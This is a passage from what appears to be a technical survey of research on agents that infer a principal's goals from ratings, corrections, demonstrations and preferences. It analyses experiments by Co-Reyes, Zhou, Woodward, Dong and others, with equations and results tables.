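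Metz and colleagues tested more types of signal on harder problems. They simulated six types: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions (a value attached to a type of situation) and comparisons between descriptions. The ten environments included simulated walking and running bodies, a robot-arm task and highway driving. For each type of signal, they generated 10,000 examples from the true reward or from expert agents and trained a network to predict reward from them. They then trained a new agent on the predicted reward, with five random seeds.

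Other signals matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice for training chat assistants, across the environments. Descriptions generally gave the best results, but demonstrations did best in one environment, a simulated swimmer. In three environments, some signals produced agents as good as the experts. In others, including the swimmer and a four-legged walker, agents trained on any of the signals did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. When Metz and colleagues added noise to the signals, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agents, particularly with corrections.

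These results are not a reliable ranking of how much each signal reveals. The simulated descriptions group similar situations together and attach the average true reward to each group, which comes close to giving the network the reward function piece by piece. Metz and colleagues also acknowledge that collecting such descriptions from people is hard. Demonstrations have the opposite problem, because the network learns only that a demonstration is better than random behaviour and so loses most of the information in the long denominator of the choice formula. The experiment also gives every signal the same number of examples, although 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far more effort than 10,000 ratings.

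Metz and colleagues found that how closely a learned reward correlated with the true one had little to do with how well an agent trained on it performed. With a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance using rewards that matched the true reward poorly, especially rewards learned from demonstrations. This is what one would expect if many different reward functions lead to the same good behaviour. With the four-legged walker, the correlation was high but the agents were mediocre. The agents were tested in the environments the signals came from, so the humanoid result does not show whether a poorly matching reward would still work after a change like the shuffle.

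Averaging the rewards learned from all six signals worked as well as the best single signal for one simulated runner. For a two-legged walker, it did no better than the six signals did on average, and sometimes worse.

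## Simulated agents trained to use language corrections and scores

Co-Reyes and colleagues' agent learns to interpret corrections by practising with a scripted teacher, rather than relying on a hand-written choice model for language. The agent attempts each task several times and reads a correction after each attempt.

### Learning to read corrections

The main test world is a six-room floor plan, and each room has a door of a different colour. The agent sees only a 7×7 patch of grid squares around itself and can't see through walls or closed doors. At the start it gets an instruction such as "Move green triangle to green square", which doesn't specify which rooms the triangle and the square are in.

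Each task has five subgoals, for example entering the blue room, picking up the green triangle, leaving the blue room, entering the purple room and going to the green square. After each attempt, a script finds the first subgoal the agent missed and turns it into a correction, such as "Enter the blue room". The agent then restarts the task and has to repeat the steps it already got right. In one example, an agent looking for a purple ball went through the grey door. After a correction to enter the green room, it found the ball there and picked it up, but carried it into the blue room. After a correction to enter the red room, it delivered the ball.

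The agent is a neural network with three parts. An instruction module turns the instruction into a list of numbers. A correction module does the same for each past attempt $\tau_i$ together with the correction $c_i$ that followed it, and averages the results over the $n$ corrections so far:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\tau_i, c_i),$$

where $f$ is a small network. A policy module combines $z$ with the instruction and the agent's current view, and produces a probability for each action. Averaging lets the agent take in any number of corrections, but it also discards their order.

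Before training the agent, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained an expert for each task by reinforcement learning. In the rooms, the expert earned 100 points for each subgoal and lost a little at every step, depending on its distance from the next one. The agent's own training then went as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task with only the instruction.
2. The expert labels every state that the agent reached with the action it would have taken there.
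3. The script gives a correction.
4. The agent attempts the task again, with its earlier attempts and corrections as extra inputs, and the expert labels the new attempt.
5. After five corrections, or once the agent succeeds, training moves to the next task. When the agent has been through all the tasks, a supervised update changes its weights to make the expert's actions more likely, and the whole process repeats.

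With $L$ for the instruction, $s$ for a state and $a^*$ for the expert's action in that state, the update looks for the weights $\phi$ that maximise

$$\sum \log \pi_\phi(a^* \mid s, L, \tau, c).$$

Only the expert has information about which rooms matter, so the agent has to use the corrections to predict the expert's actions well, and it learns what they mean by doing so. The labels cover states that the agent reached (a procedure called DAgger), so it also practises recovering from its own mistakes, which the expert's runs would not contain.

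Training in the rooms took six rounds on 1,700 tasks and used 51,000 corrections. A script can easily provide that many, but it would be a lot to ask of people. The method also needs a reward function to train the experts on each training task, but it doesn't need one for new tasks.

### Results in the rooms

On new tasks, the agent completed an average of 0.066 of the subgoals before any correction, 0.46 after one correction, 0.65 after two and 0.82 after five. An average of 0.82 means about four of the five subgoals, not that the agent delivered the object 82% of the time. An agent of the same design that received all five subgoals in advance averaged 0.73. A new agent trained on each task by reinforcement learning eventually did better, but took more than 1,000 attempts to reach a similar level.

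Co-Reyes and colleagues conclude that their agent did better with less information, as it was told only about the subgoals it missed. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the corrected agent was on its sixth attempt and could learn from the earlier ones. However, it still reached 0.77 when they removed the record of those attempts from its inputs.

The instruction leaves out only two facts, the object's room and the delivery room, so an agent that understood the instruction and executed it perfectly would need at most two corrections. After two corrections, the trained agent had completed only 0.65 of the subgoals, so some of the later corrections must have repaired forgotten steps or clumsy moves. In one failure, the agent had found a green ball and carried it out of its room, but when the script directed it to the green goal, it went there without the ball.

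To find out which inputs mattered, Co-Reyes and colleagues removed them one at a time. They also tried other kinds of correction, and objects that the agent had never seen in training. The table gives the average share of subgoals completed:

| Version | 1 correction | 3 corrections | 5 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| No instruction | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
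| No record of past attempts | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Latest correction only | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Objects not seen in training | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Directions instead of subgoals | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Yes/no messages instead of subgoals | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Of the three removals, keeping only the latest correction hurt performance the most. That agent got worse, from 0.49 after its first correction to 0.44 after its second, because it tended to forget what it had done before. For example, if its only correction is "Pick up the green triangle", it no longer has the sentence that told it where the triangle was.

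The instruction and the past attempts mattered much less. "Enter the blue room" means the same thing whatever the agent did last time, unlike "the green one next to it".

### Following a step or inferring a goal

It isn't clear from these results whether the agent infers what the principal wants or just carries out the next step. An agent that only follows steps does what each sentence describes. An agent that infers a goal uses the sentence to revise its estimate of what the principal wants, so its behaviour can also change in ways the sentence didn't mention.

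One correction names one subgoal, worth 0.2, but the first correction raised the average by 0.39. After hearing which room to enter, the agent must often have picked up the object and left the room without further help. But the agent with no instruction improved by just as much, though nobody had told it which object to fetch. It probably went in, picked something up and came out, a routine that suits every task in this building and requires no inference about the goal.

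The agent mostly doesn't need to infer the goal, because the script's initial instruction states what the principal wants and each correction names a step. "Enter the blue room" is closer to correcting a fact than correcting a goal, since it tells the agent where the triangle is. Moving the triangle to another room after the last correction could test for goal inference. An agent that only follows steps would still go to the blue room and pick up whatever was there, while an agent that had inferred the goal would keep looking for the triangle.

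The test tasks were also similar to the training tasks. There are six possible rooms for the object, five for the goal, 18 kinds of object and six goal colours, which makes 3,240 possible tasks. Training used 1,700 of them, and if these were a random sample, each pair of rooms appeared in nearly 60 training tasks. The test with unseen objects was a little harder, and the agent's average after five corrections fell from 0.82 to 0.75. In that test, the agent might have to fetch a green triangle after training with green squares and blue triangles but no green triangles. It never encountered a new word, because a hand-written grammar generates all the sentences. Co-Reyes and colleagues call this "fake language" and suggest real language as a next step.

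### Comparing words, directions, verdicts and scores

For the last two rows of the table, the script gave directions, such as "goal room is southwest", or yes/no messages, such as "you are in the wrong room". After five corrections, directions got the agent to 0.56 and yes/no messages to 0.09. Co-Reyes and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in each type. (Their slides credit a language correction with 230 bits and scalar feedback with one, although choosing among 30 pairs of rooms takes fewer than five.)

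The order is what theory predicts, but the agent could have done much better than 0.09 with yes/no messages. If it had tried one room per attempt and never returned to a room the script had called wrong, it would have found the right room by the sixth attempt at the latest. There it could have recognised the object from the instruction, picked it up and left, which would have given it at least 0.6. Even with no feedback, an agent that chose rooms at random and did everything else perfectly would average about 0.11, compared with the trained agent's 0.066.

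So the agent had not learned to search, possibly because of how Co-Reyes and colleagues trained it. The expert knew where the object was and went straight there, so its labels contained no examples of searching. The network also receives only every 25th state of a 100-step past attempt, so it may often have been unable to tell which room the script's phrase "the wrong room" referred to. The 0.09 may therefore reflect the training as well as the signal.

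In the other test world, a gripper has to push one of three movable blocks to a target position on a surface with five fixed blocks. The instruction is deliberately ambiguous, for example "Move red close to magenta", but the principal has an exact position in mind. The corrections indicate a direction ("Move a little left"), a relation to another block ("Move left of the white block"), or the right block to push ("Touch the red block"). Unlike in the rooms, the score measures how much closer the block ends up to the target, so 0.90 means that it ended 90% closer than it started. The agent averaged 0.65 with no corrections, 0.80 after one and 0.90 after five, against 0.96 for an agent that received the exact coordinates. Its score without corrections is much higher than in the rooms because "close to magenta" already gives the rough position.

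Co-Reyes and colleagues also trained a version of the agent that received the total reward for each attempt instead of a sentence. It did poorly in the rooms but reasonably well at pushing blocks. They suggest that scores or preferences may be adequate substitutes for language in continuous tasks like block pushing.

The reward formulas probably account for much of the difference. In the block world, the reward at each step falls as the gripper gets farther from the block, and five times as steeply as the block gets farther from the target. If pushing the block left earns a better total than pushing it right, the target is probably on the left, so the agent can use the totals to home in on it. In the rooms, the total depends mostly on how many subgoals the agent completed. An agent that entered the wrong room can see from its total that it completed none, but it learns little about which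 of the other five rooms to try.

The block world is also a better test of whether an agent infers a goal, because the principal's exact target is hidden and the agent can interpret "Move a little left" only if it knows where the block ended up. A record of past attempts should therefore matter more here than in the rooms, but the researchers removed it only in the rooms.

### A demonstration, then one attempt

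A person can also demonstrate a task once and then judge the agent's attempt at it. In *Watch, Try, Learn*, Zhou, Jang and colleagues (2019) trained agents to learn from both signals. Their simulated gripper had to press buttons, grasp objects, push one object into another, or pick up an object and put it down at an edge of the table.

The demonstrations are deliberately ambiguous. For example, the demonstrator presses the left button, which is red. In some tasks the agent should then press the left button, and in others the red one. After the demonstration the two buttons swap places, as do the objects on the table, so the agent has to choose between the left button and the red one. The same ambiguity arose with the square and the red object in the 4×4 room. The agent then makes one attempt, receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure, and tries again.

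Zhou and colleagues train two networks. The first receives one demonstration of a task and learns to reproduce the actions from another demonstration of the same task. They then freeze this network and collect its attempts at the training tasks. The second network receives the demonstration, the attempt and the reward, and also learns to reproduce the actions from another demonstration. Because the networks are separate, training the second does not change the attempts it learns from, so the whole procedure needed only about 1,500 attempts. People recorded the 1,536 demonstrations in virtual reality.

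On tasks with new objects, an agent that saw only a demonstration of the task succeeded 30% of the time, while an agent that also made one attempt and saw its reward succeeded 42% of the time. An agent that had learned to imitate the demonstrators, but saw no demonstration of the new task, succeeded 9% of the time. Further training with reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 39% after 2,500 attempts at each task.

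An attempt can help the agent identify the goal or learn the method. In a simpler experiment, Zhou and colleagues reversed the joints of a simulated arm at random in each task. The demonstration showed which object to reach for, but the agent could only find out how its joints worked by moving them, so it learned only the method from its attempt.

The button and object tasks mix the two kinds of help, but Zhou and colleagues watched videos of an agent that worked from camera images attempting about 100 test tasks, and sorted the outcomes, which makes it possible to separate the two. (They report 100 tasks, but their counts add up to 103.)

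| First attempt | Then missed the right object | Then chose the wrong object | Then succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the right object | 23 | 12 | 15 |
| Chose the wrong object | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Succeeded | 6 | 3 | 20 |

Successes rose from 29 on the first attempt to 43 on the second. But the agent chose the wrong object or location 24 times on the first attempt and 26 on the second, so all of the improvement came from fewer misses. Judging by these counts, the reward made the agent better at carrying out the task but no better at identifying it.

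The agent can get a reward of zero either by grasping the wrong object or by reaching for the right one and missing. After grasping the wrong object, it should switch to the other one, but in 11 of those 24 cases it chose wrongly again. A miss is no evidence against the right object, but in 12 of the 50 cases where the agent missed, it then went for the wrong one. Some of these switches may have been reasonable guesses, because the demonstration was still ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues identify these misses as a common cause of failure, and they hope to find ways to get more information from the first attempt even when it fails.

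### A partner who knows the task

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, did not specify the signal in advance, whereas Co-Reyes and colleagues decided beforehand what the corrections would be. They trained two networks together, a principal that knows the task and an assistant that doesn't. Both move around a 5×5 grid with ten objects for ten steps, and both are trained on a reward of +1 whenever either of them collects an object of the right type and −1 for the wrong type. They can communicate only by moving. The assistant's network has a memory, and it doesn't see the reward during the episode, so it has to work out the right type from what the principal does. This is an assistance game in which the principal learns too.

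When the principal lost 0.4 points for each step it took, the pair averaged 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 for a principal trained to work alone. The assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6. The pair averaged 4.0 when the assistant knew the right type from the start and 2.0 when it had no memory. Having to infer the goal therefore lowered the pair's score only a little, but the assistant needed its memory to infer it.

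The assistant could also learn from the principal's stillness. In a similar experiment, *Training an Interactive Helper* (2019), the knowledgeable partner collects the first object to appear if it is the right type and otherwise stays where it is. If the partner doesn't move, the helper infers that the other type is the right one. The partner averaged 9.29 points out of 10 with a helper and 5.99 alone, and took about 4 actions per episode instead of about 29. A scripted teacher that speaks after every attempt gives an agent no chance to learn to draw inferences from silence.

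The networks behaved differently when Woodward and colleagues changed the conditions. When each network could see only one square around itself, the assistant stayed with the principal until it saw an action that revealed the right type, then went off to collect objects on its own. In another version, the assistant was given the right type in half of the tasks, so the principal had less reason to reveal it unprompted. An assistant without this information moved to where the principal could see it. This worked as a question, and the principal responded by approaching an object and moving one step closer only if the object was worth collecting.

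Woodward and colleagues then replaced the principal with people. Ten participants each played 20 games with an assistant and 20 without, collecting lemons or plums. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. An assistant paired with its training principal averaged 4.6. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. Excluding those games, people averaged 4.7 with the assistant, statistically the same as the trained principal.

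These figures imply that the games in which the assistant got the goal wrong averaged only about half a point, far less than people earned alone. So the assistant usually helped, but people would have done better without it when it misread them. Its implicit choice model came from one particular partner, and people don't always move as that partner did. Woodward and colleagues noticed that some pairs developed private habits, such as always taking their first step in the same direction, and that the direction differed between training runs. They recommend training an assistant with many partners, a remedy also mentioned for the agent that followed an incorrect guide. They add that an assistant can learn only from the kinds of behaviour that emerged in training.

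### Asking yes/no questions

An agent could learn much more from yes/no answers if it chose the questions. In *Ask Before You Act*, Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find a green goal square in a building. The agent could submit statements such as "green goal is north" to a program that knew the layout and replied true or false. They rewarded the agent for asking about objects that existed and penalised it for ungrammatical questions. They trained it in buildings with two rooms, then tested it in buildings with four.

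The agent averaged a reward of 0.71 in the larger buildings, against 0.20 for a similar agent that could not ask questions. But when the program gave random answers, the agent still averaged 0.57. So about 70% of the benefit of asking questions didn't depend on whether the answers were true, although the results varied a lot between runs. Most of the agent's questions were about the green goal, and it sometimes appeared to ignore the answers. Murphy and colleagues suggest that it may have used some answers later, since it had a memory.

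This agent's weights kept changing during the test, so it is not an example of in-context adaptation. It was always trying to reach the green square, so it had no hidden goal to discover, and its questions could only help it find the way. The assistant that moved into the principal's view is closer to a robot asking its principal what she wants.

### Corrections in newer systems

More recent work on simulated robots often starts from a large model that already understands language, so there is less need for 51,000 practice corrections to teach words like "left". *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes an adapter, an add-on module that can revise the actions of a robot-control model without changing that model's weights. The adapter takes in correction language, information about where things are, the actions so far and the model's proposed action.

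In a test on 12 tasks with 120 episodes, removing the correction language, the task description and the spatial information reduced the success rate to 43%, close to that of the model without the adapter. Because the test removed all three inputs at once, it doesn't show how much the corrections alone contributed.

Other systems store corrections outside the network so they last beyond one episode. *EnactOpt* (2026) cites DROC, a 2024 system that turns people's language corrections into written knowledge it can look up later. EnactOpt rewrites a robot's written skills and the code that selects the input to its underlying models, without changing those models. Storing a correction can save the principal from repeating it, but the robot then has to decide which later tasks it applies to. For example, "not that mug" may have applied only to one morning's coffee.

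## Simulated agents trained on preferences alone

A preference carries at most one bit of information, so an agent that learns from preferences alone needs many of them or some other evidence about the goal. Dong and colleagues trained such agents in simulation by adapting a method that originally used rewards.

### Predicting the best action from a log

The original method comes from Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models. For each training task they record a log $D$ of states, actions and rewards, which may come from random behaviour. They then pick a state $s$ from the same task, find the best action there, $a^*$, and adjust the network's weights to minimise

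$$-\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the probability the network gives to that action. The same state calls for different actions in different tasks, so the network can predict well only if it works out from the log which task it is in. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts to a new task by reading a log from it. Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, call this in-context reinforcement learning.

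The labels, like those from Co-Reyes and colleagues' expert, never show anyone searching, but here the trained network explores anyway. When the log is empty, the best action differs across possible tasks, so a network that predicts well spreads its probability over several actions. An agent that samples from those probabilities tries different actions and adds the results to its log. Lee and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, this amounts to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws one task at random from its current belief and acts as if that task were the real one. On slot-machine problems with five arms, the network explored about as well as algorithms designed for the purpose.

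To use this method with preferences alone, a designer has to replace both the rewards in the log and the best-action labels.

### Ten questions and some wrong answers

Earlier work had removed rewards only at test time. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, used rewards to train simulated bodies on tasks such as running in a chosen direction. Their policy takes a list of numbers $z$ that stands for the task, and a second network predicts, for any $z$, which of two attempts a judge would prefer. On a new task, their agent, ANOLE, draws a pool of candidate values of $z$ and shows the judge ten pairs of attempts, one pair at a time. It then acts on the candidate whose predictions matched the judge's choices most often.

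If the judge never made mistakes, the agent could discard a candidate after one wrong prediction, and ten well-chosen questions could narrow 1,024 candidates down to one. With a fallible judge, this rule would make the agent discard the true goal after a single wrong answer. Ren and colleagues treat this as a version of a known guessing game in information theory in which some of the answers are lies. Suppose the agent allows for up to two wrong answers in ten. It weights each candidate by the number of ways the judge could still err without going over the limit. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, which counts the ways to make zero, one or two errors. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it correctly has a weight of 46, and one that didn't has a weight of 10. The agent always asks about the pair of attempts that splits the total weight most evenly.

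These weights also determine how much the errors reduce the number of candidates that can be told apart. Ten answers can form 1,024 patterns, and each candidate takes up 56 of them, so ten questions can reliably separate at most 18 candidates.

In the experiments, a simulated judge answered wrongly 20% of the time. At that rate, more than two of the ten answers are wrong in about a third of cases, so an allowance of two is often too small. ANOLE did much better than a version that discarded candidates after one mismatch, although the two did equally well when the judge made no mistakes. It also beat a recurrent network that inferred the task directly from the comparisons. ANOLE's candidate pool gave better results than that network even when the questions were random.

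Ren and colleagues also tested ANOLE with human feedback, and 6.2% of the participants' answers were wrong. But the participants compared attempts against a goal direction that the researchers had assigned and displayed on screen, which is probably easier than judging by a vaguer goal of their own.

### Comparing single steps and whole attempts

Dong and colleagues returned to a network that takes the comparisons directly as input, and removed rewards from training as well. In the step-wise version, the log records two possible actions at each state and which one the judge preferred, and the preferred action determines the next state. In the whole-attempt version, the log records two complete attempts and which one the judge preferred. A 100-step attempt therefore produces 100 preferences in the step-wise version, while the whole-attempt version produces one preference for every two attempts.

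The judge is a program that follows the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If two options have values $u_1$ and $u_2$, it prefers the first with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \sigma(u_1 - u_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_1 - u_2)}}.$$

This is the choice formula for two options, with the reliability β set to 1. If the two options have equal values, the judge picks at random. If their values differ by 1, the judge picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time.

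For whole attempts, the value is the total true reward. For single steps, it is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)$, which is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts perfectly afterwards, minus the reward it could expect by acting perfectly throughout. The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones. The agent never sees any of these values.

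### The step-wise loss

The simplest of the new agents, DP²T, follows Lee and colleagues' method but has preferences in its log instead of rewards. It still needs the best-action labels during training. A second method, in-context preference optimization (ICPO), avoids the need for these labels by having the policy also serve as a model of the judge's values.

Suppose we had a utility $A(a)$ that scored each action in the current state, given the log. A cautious policy π would choose high-scoring actions without departing too far from some reference policy $\pi_b$, so it would maximise

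$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,A(a) \;-\; \kappa \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}.$$

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_b)$, which measures how far π is from the reference, and κ sets the price of departing from it. (Dong and colleagues write β for κ, and in their main text they print the divergence with its arguments swapped. The solution below requires the order given here, which their appendix uses.) If we put both sums under one logarithm, the expression becomes

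$$-\kappa \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)\,e^{A(a)/\kappa}}.$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\pi_b(a)\,e^{A(a)/\kappa}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{a'} \pi_b(a')\,e^{A(a')/\kappa},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The expression then equals $\kappa \log Z - \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Solving for the utility gives

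$$A(a) = \kappa\left(\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_b(a)} + \log Z\right).$$

So anyone who knows the best policy also knows the utility, apart from a constant that is the same for every action in that state. A designer can therefore skip the utility and train only the policy network, $T_\theta(a \mid s, D)$. Putting the utility into the Bradley–Terry formula for a preferred action $a^+$ and a rejected action $a^-$ cancels the constant:

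$$P(a^+ \succ a^-) = \sigma\!\left(\kappa\left[\log\frac{T_\theta(a^+ \mid s, D)}{\pi_b(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{T_\theta(a^- \mid s, D)}{\pi_b(a^- \mid s)}\right]\right).$$

Dong and colleagues choose a reference policy that picks actions uniformly at random, so its terms cancel too. (Direct preference optimization, a method for fine-tuning language models, makes the same substitution.) With κ = 1 and $p$ for the network's probabilities, this leaves $p^+/(p^+ + p^-)$, the preferred action's share of the two actions' combined probability.

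This share has a weakness. In a world with five actions, suppose that the network gives the preferred action a probability of 0.9 and the rejected one 0.009. The share is 99%. It is also 99% if the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.0002, although that agent would almost always do something else. Dong and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected action's term by a number λ between 0 and 1. The final loss, summed over tasks $i$ and steps $h$, is

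$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i,h} \log \sigma\Big(\kappa\big[\log T_\theta(a^+_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h}, D_i) - \lambda \log T_\theta(a^-_{i,h} \mid s_{i,h}, D_i)\big]\Big).$$

With λ = 0.5, the first network now scores 0.90 and the second 0.59, so training favours the one that would take the preferred action. These scores are no longer probabilities of the judge's answers, so λ is a practical fix and not part of the derivation. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues had used a nearly identical weighted loss in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) to train agents on one task at a time, and they proved that it breaks ties of this kind in favour of the actions in the data. Dong and colleagues add the log $D$, which lets one network serve many tasks.

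A robot arm's actions are lists of numbers, so the network predicts a single action μ and the policy is a bell curve of fixed width around it. The loss depends on the difference between two squared distances, $\|a^- - \mu\|^2 - \|a^+ - \mu\|^2$. The $\|\mu\|^2$ terms cancel, so if the judge always preferred $a^+$, the loss would keep pushing μ away from $a^-$, even past $a^+$. Multiplying the preferred action's term by some λ above 1 makes the push stop at $a^+ + (a^+ - a^-)/(\lambda - 1)$. In the arm experiments, Dong and colleagues scaled the preferred term and found that larger values of λ worked better, while in the grid world they scaled the rejected term and found that smaller values did. Both changes give the preferred action relatively more weight, but the experiments leave open which term designers should scale.

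### Turning whole-attempt comparisons into rewards

For whole attempts, Dong and colleagues' method, in-context reward generation (ICRG), trains a network $R_\psi(s, a \mid D)$ to assign a reward to every step so that the preferred attempt gets the higher total:

$$\max_\psi \sum_i \log \sigma\!\left(\sum_h R_\psi(s^+_{i,h}, a^+_{i,h} \mid D_i) - \sum_h R_\psi(s^-_{i,h}, a^-_{i,h} \mid D_i)\right).$$

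Many different step-by-step rewards produce the same totals. Dong and colleagues look for any reward that puts the attempts in the right order, and don't claim to recover the true one.

The network then labels all the recorded attempts with predicted rewards, and a reward-based learner trains on them as if the rewards were real. This learner, which comes from *In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Historical Data*, imitates the logged actions but gives more weight to those that did better than expected, so it needs no best-action labels. On a new task, the system receives one pair of attempts with the judge's answer and a third attempt with no rewards. It predicts rewards for the third attempt, and the policy reads that attempt and acts.

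### Results in DarkRoom and on the robot arm

DarkRoom is a 10×10 grid with a goal square that the agent can't see. The agent has 100 steps and five actions, including staying put. Dong and colleagues trained on 80 goal squares and tested on the other 20. The second environment is the reaching task from the Meta-World benchmark, where a simulated arm has 150 steps to move its hand to a target point. It has 45 targets for training and 5 for testing. The logs came from behaviour of low, medium or high quality. In DarkRoom, these were policies that mixed random and perfect moves and earned about 20%, 40% or 80% of the best possible reward.

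For comparison, they ran Lee and colleagues' method with full rewards and best-action labels, and trained a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch for 1,000 episodes on each test task. They plot the scores but don't give a table.

With step-wise preferences in DarkRoom, the reward-trained network did best overall, but the preference-trained agents matched it when the log was high quality. ICPO did about as well as DP²T throughout, although it had no best-action labels. On the robot arm, ICPO consistently beat both DP²T and the reward-trained network. Dong and colleagues suggest that a label naming one best action is less informative when actions are continuous.

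Whole-attempt preferences gave weaker results. On the arm, ICRG consistently beat DP²T and clearly improved on the behaviour in its logs when that behaviour was of low or medium quality. Dong and colleagues report that their preference-trained agents considerably outperformed agents that learned from scratch. The preference-trained agents received at most three attempts at test time instead of 1,000 episodes, though they had already trained on dozens of related tasks.

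ICPO also did well on choice problems that involve no movement. The agent has 200 rounds to find the best of 20 options, and in each round it picks two and is told which is better. ICPO found good options faster than Double Thompson Sampling, a strong hand-designed algorithm, partly because the value of every option depended on ten hidden features that were the same in all the problems. ICPO could learn these features from the 100,000 logs of such problems it was trained on, whereas Double Thompson Sampling makes no use of them.

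### What the logs reveal without the answers

It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the preferences. The goal in DarkRoom could be any of 100 squares, so identifying it takes about 6.6 bits of information. In the whole-attempt version, the agent receives one answer, which provides at most one bit, so most of what it learns about the goal must come from the attempts.

The attempts alone can reveal the goal. In one pair that Dong and colleagues show, the agent spent 68 of its 100 steps on the goal square in one attempt and 71 in the other, so anyone could find the goal from either attempt by looking for where the agent stopped. Such a log is close to a demonstration, and the judge's answer adds very little.

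The step-wise version has enough answers to identify the goal, even though some are wrong. But the environment also follows the preferred action in this version, so the recorded path tends to drift towards the goal. Scrambling the judge's answers would separate the information in the answers from the information in the path, but Dong and colleagues report no such test.

According to the paper's appendix, the arm in the arm experiments observes the position of its target. If so, the goal was never hidden, and the experiments show that preferences can teach a skill but not that an agent can infer a goal from them. That would also help explain why the reward-trained network had no advantage. The appendix may be wrong about this, because agents in this benchmark usually have to discover the target. For instance, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes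 its single-skill tasks as variations in hidden parameters.

### A judge that knows the best move

The step-wise judge has much more information than a person would. If the agent earns a point for every step it spends on the goal square, as the printed pair suggests, moving towards the goal rather than away gains two points, because the agent arrives two steps sooner. The judge therefore picks the right move 88% of the time, however far away the goal is. A person could also pick the right move in an empty grid, but people may well want to use preferences for tasks they can't perform themselves, where they often won't know which of two small movements is better.

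For the arm, Dong and colleagues had no formula for the optimal advantage, so they trained a controller on each task with ordinary rewards and used its estimates. The agent received no rewards, but the judge's answers still depended on first writing a reward function and solving every training task.

When comparing whole attempts, the judge only adds up rewards, but more precisely than a person could. It would prefer the attempt with 71 steps on the goal to the one with 68 about 95% of the time. In a small test, Dong and colleagues told several language models where the goal was and asked them to compare attempts. Open models from the Qwen2.5 family did poorly, mainly because they miscounted visits to the goal. GPT-4.1's choices matched the true reward on all 100 pairs, and in the published example it wrote a short program to count the visits.

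In other cases this judge misses differences that a person would notice. If neither attempt reaches the goal, both totals are zero and the judge picks one at random, even when one attempt came much closer. Hejna and colleagues make this objection to adding up rewards in general. They cite evidence that people judge an attempt by how far it falls short of the best behaviour, which is how the step-wise judge works.

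Real preferences may not fit that model either. Hejna and colleagues tested their method on human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping bodies. It scored 109 on one hopping dataset, where the next best method scored 89, but only 48 on one walking dataset, where the best method scored 77. They suspect that the preferences in the walking dataset didn't follow their model, because a single person had produced them by applying rules planned in advance. Dong and colleagues say they assume nothing about how preferences arise, but their losses have the same Bradley–Terry form as their judge, so their experiments don't test what happens when the two differ.

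The agents also needed many comparisons in training. For step-wise preferences in DarkRoom, Dong and colleagues recorded 1,000 attempts on each of 80 tasks, yielding up to 8 million comparisons. For whole-attempt preferences, they used 5,000 pairs per task, or 400,000 in all. They argue that training spreads the cost over many tasks and that language models could supply the comparisons cheaply.

### New tasks, and questions the agent can't ask

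The test goals were new squares in the same room and new targets for the same arm. Dong and colleagues assume that test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. Agents that receive rewards can also fail outside the training distribution. The agent in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* became nearly perfect at variations of a single arm skill, but after training on 45 different tasks it failed on five it had not practised.

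Dong and colleagues' agents also have to work with whatever comparisons are already in the log. In the whole-attempt experiments, both attempts in a pair came from equally good behaviour, so many of the comparisons were probably close and gave the agent little information. ANOLE could have picked a more informative pair because it kept an explicit list of candidate goals. A transformer that maps a log straight to an action has no such list. In *Heuristic Transformer*, Dippel, Peng and Lisitsa similarly criticise in-context reinforcement learning in general for leaving the network to infer its uncertainty about rewards from raw experience, and they propose adding an explicit belief. Dong and colleagues name choosing which comparisons to request as future work, but they mean the comparisons used in training.

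## Language models trained to use feedback within a conversation

A language model reads the whole conversation before each reply, so a user's correction can change what it does next without changing its weights. Ordinary training gives it little practice at this. Reinforcement learning on maths problems, for example, usually scores one answer per problem, so the model never has to try again after someone points out a mistake. In February 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind published methods for training models to make that second attempt. Klissarov and colleagues call their method RL²F, for reinforcement learning with language feedback, a name that also alludes to *RL²*. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026) takes the term "social meta-learning" from psychology, where it describes how children learn to learn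 from other people.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

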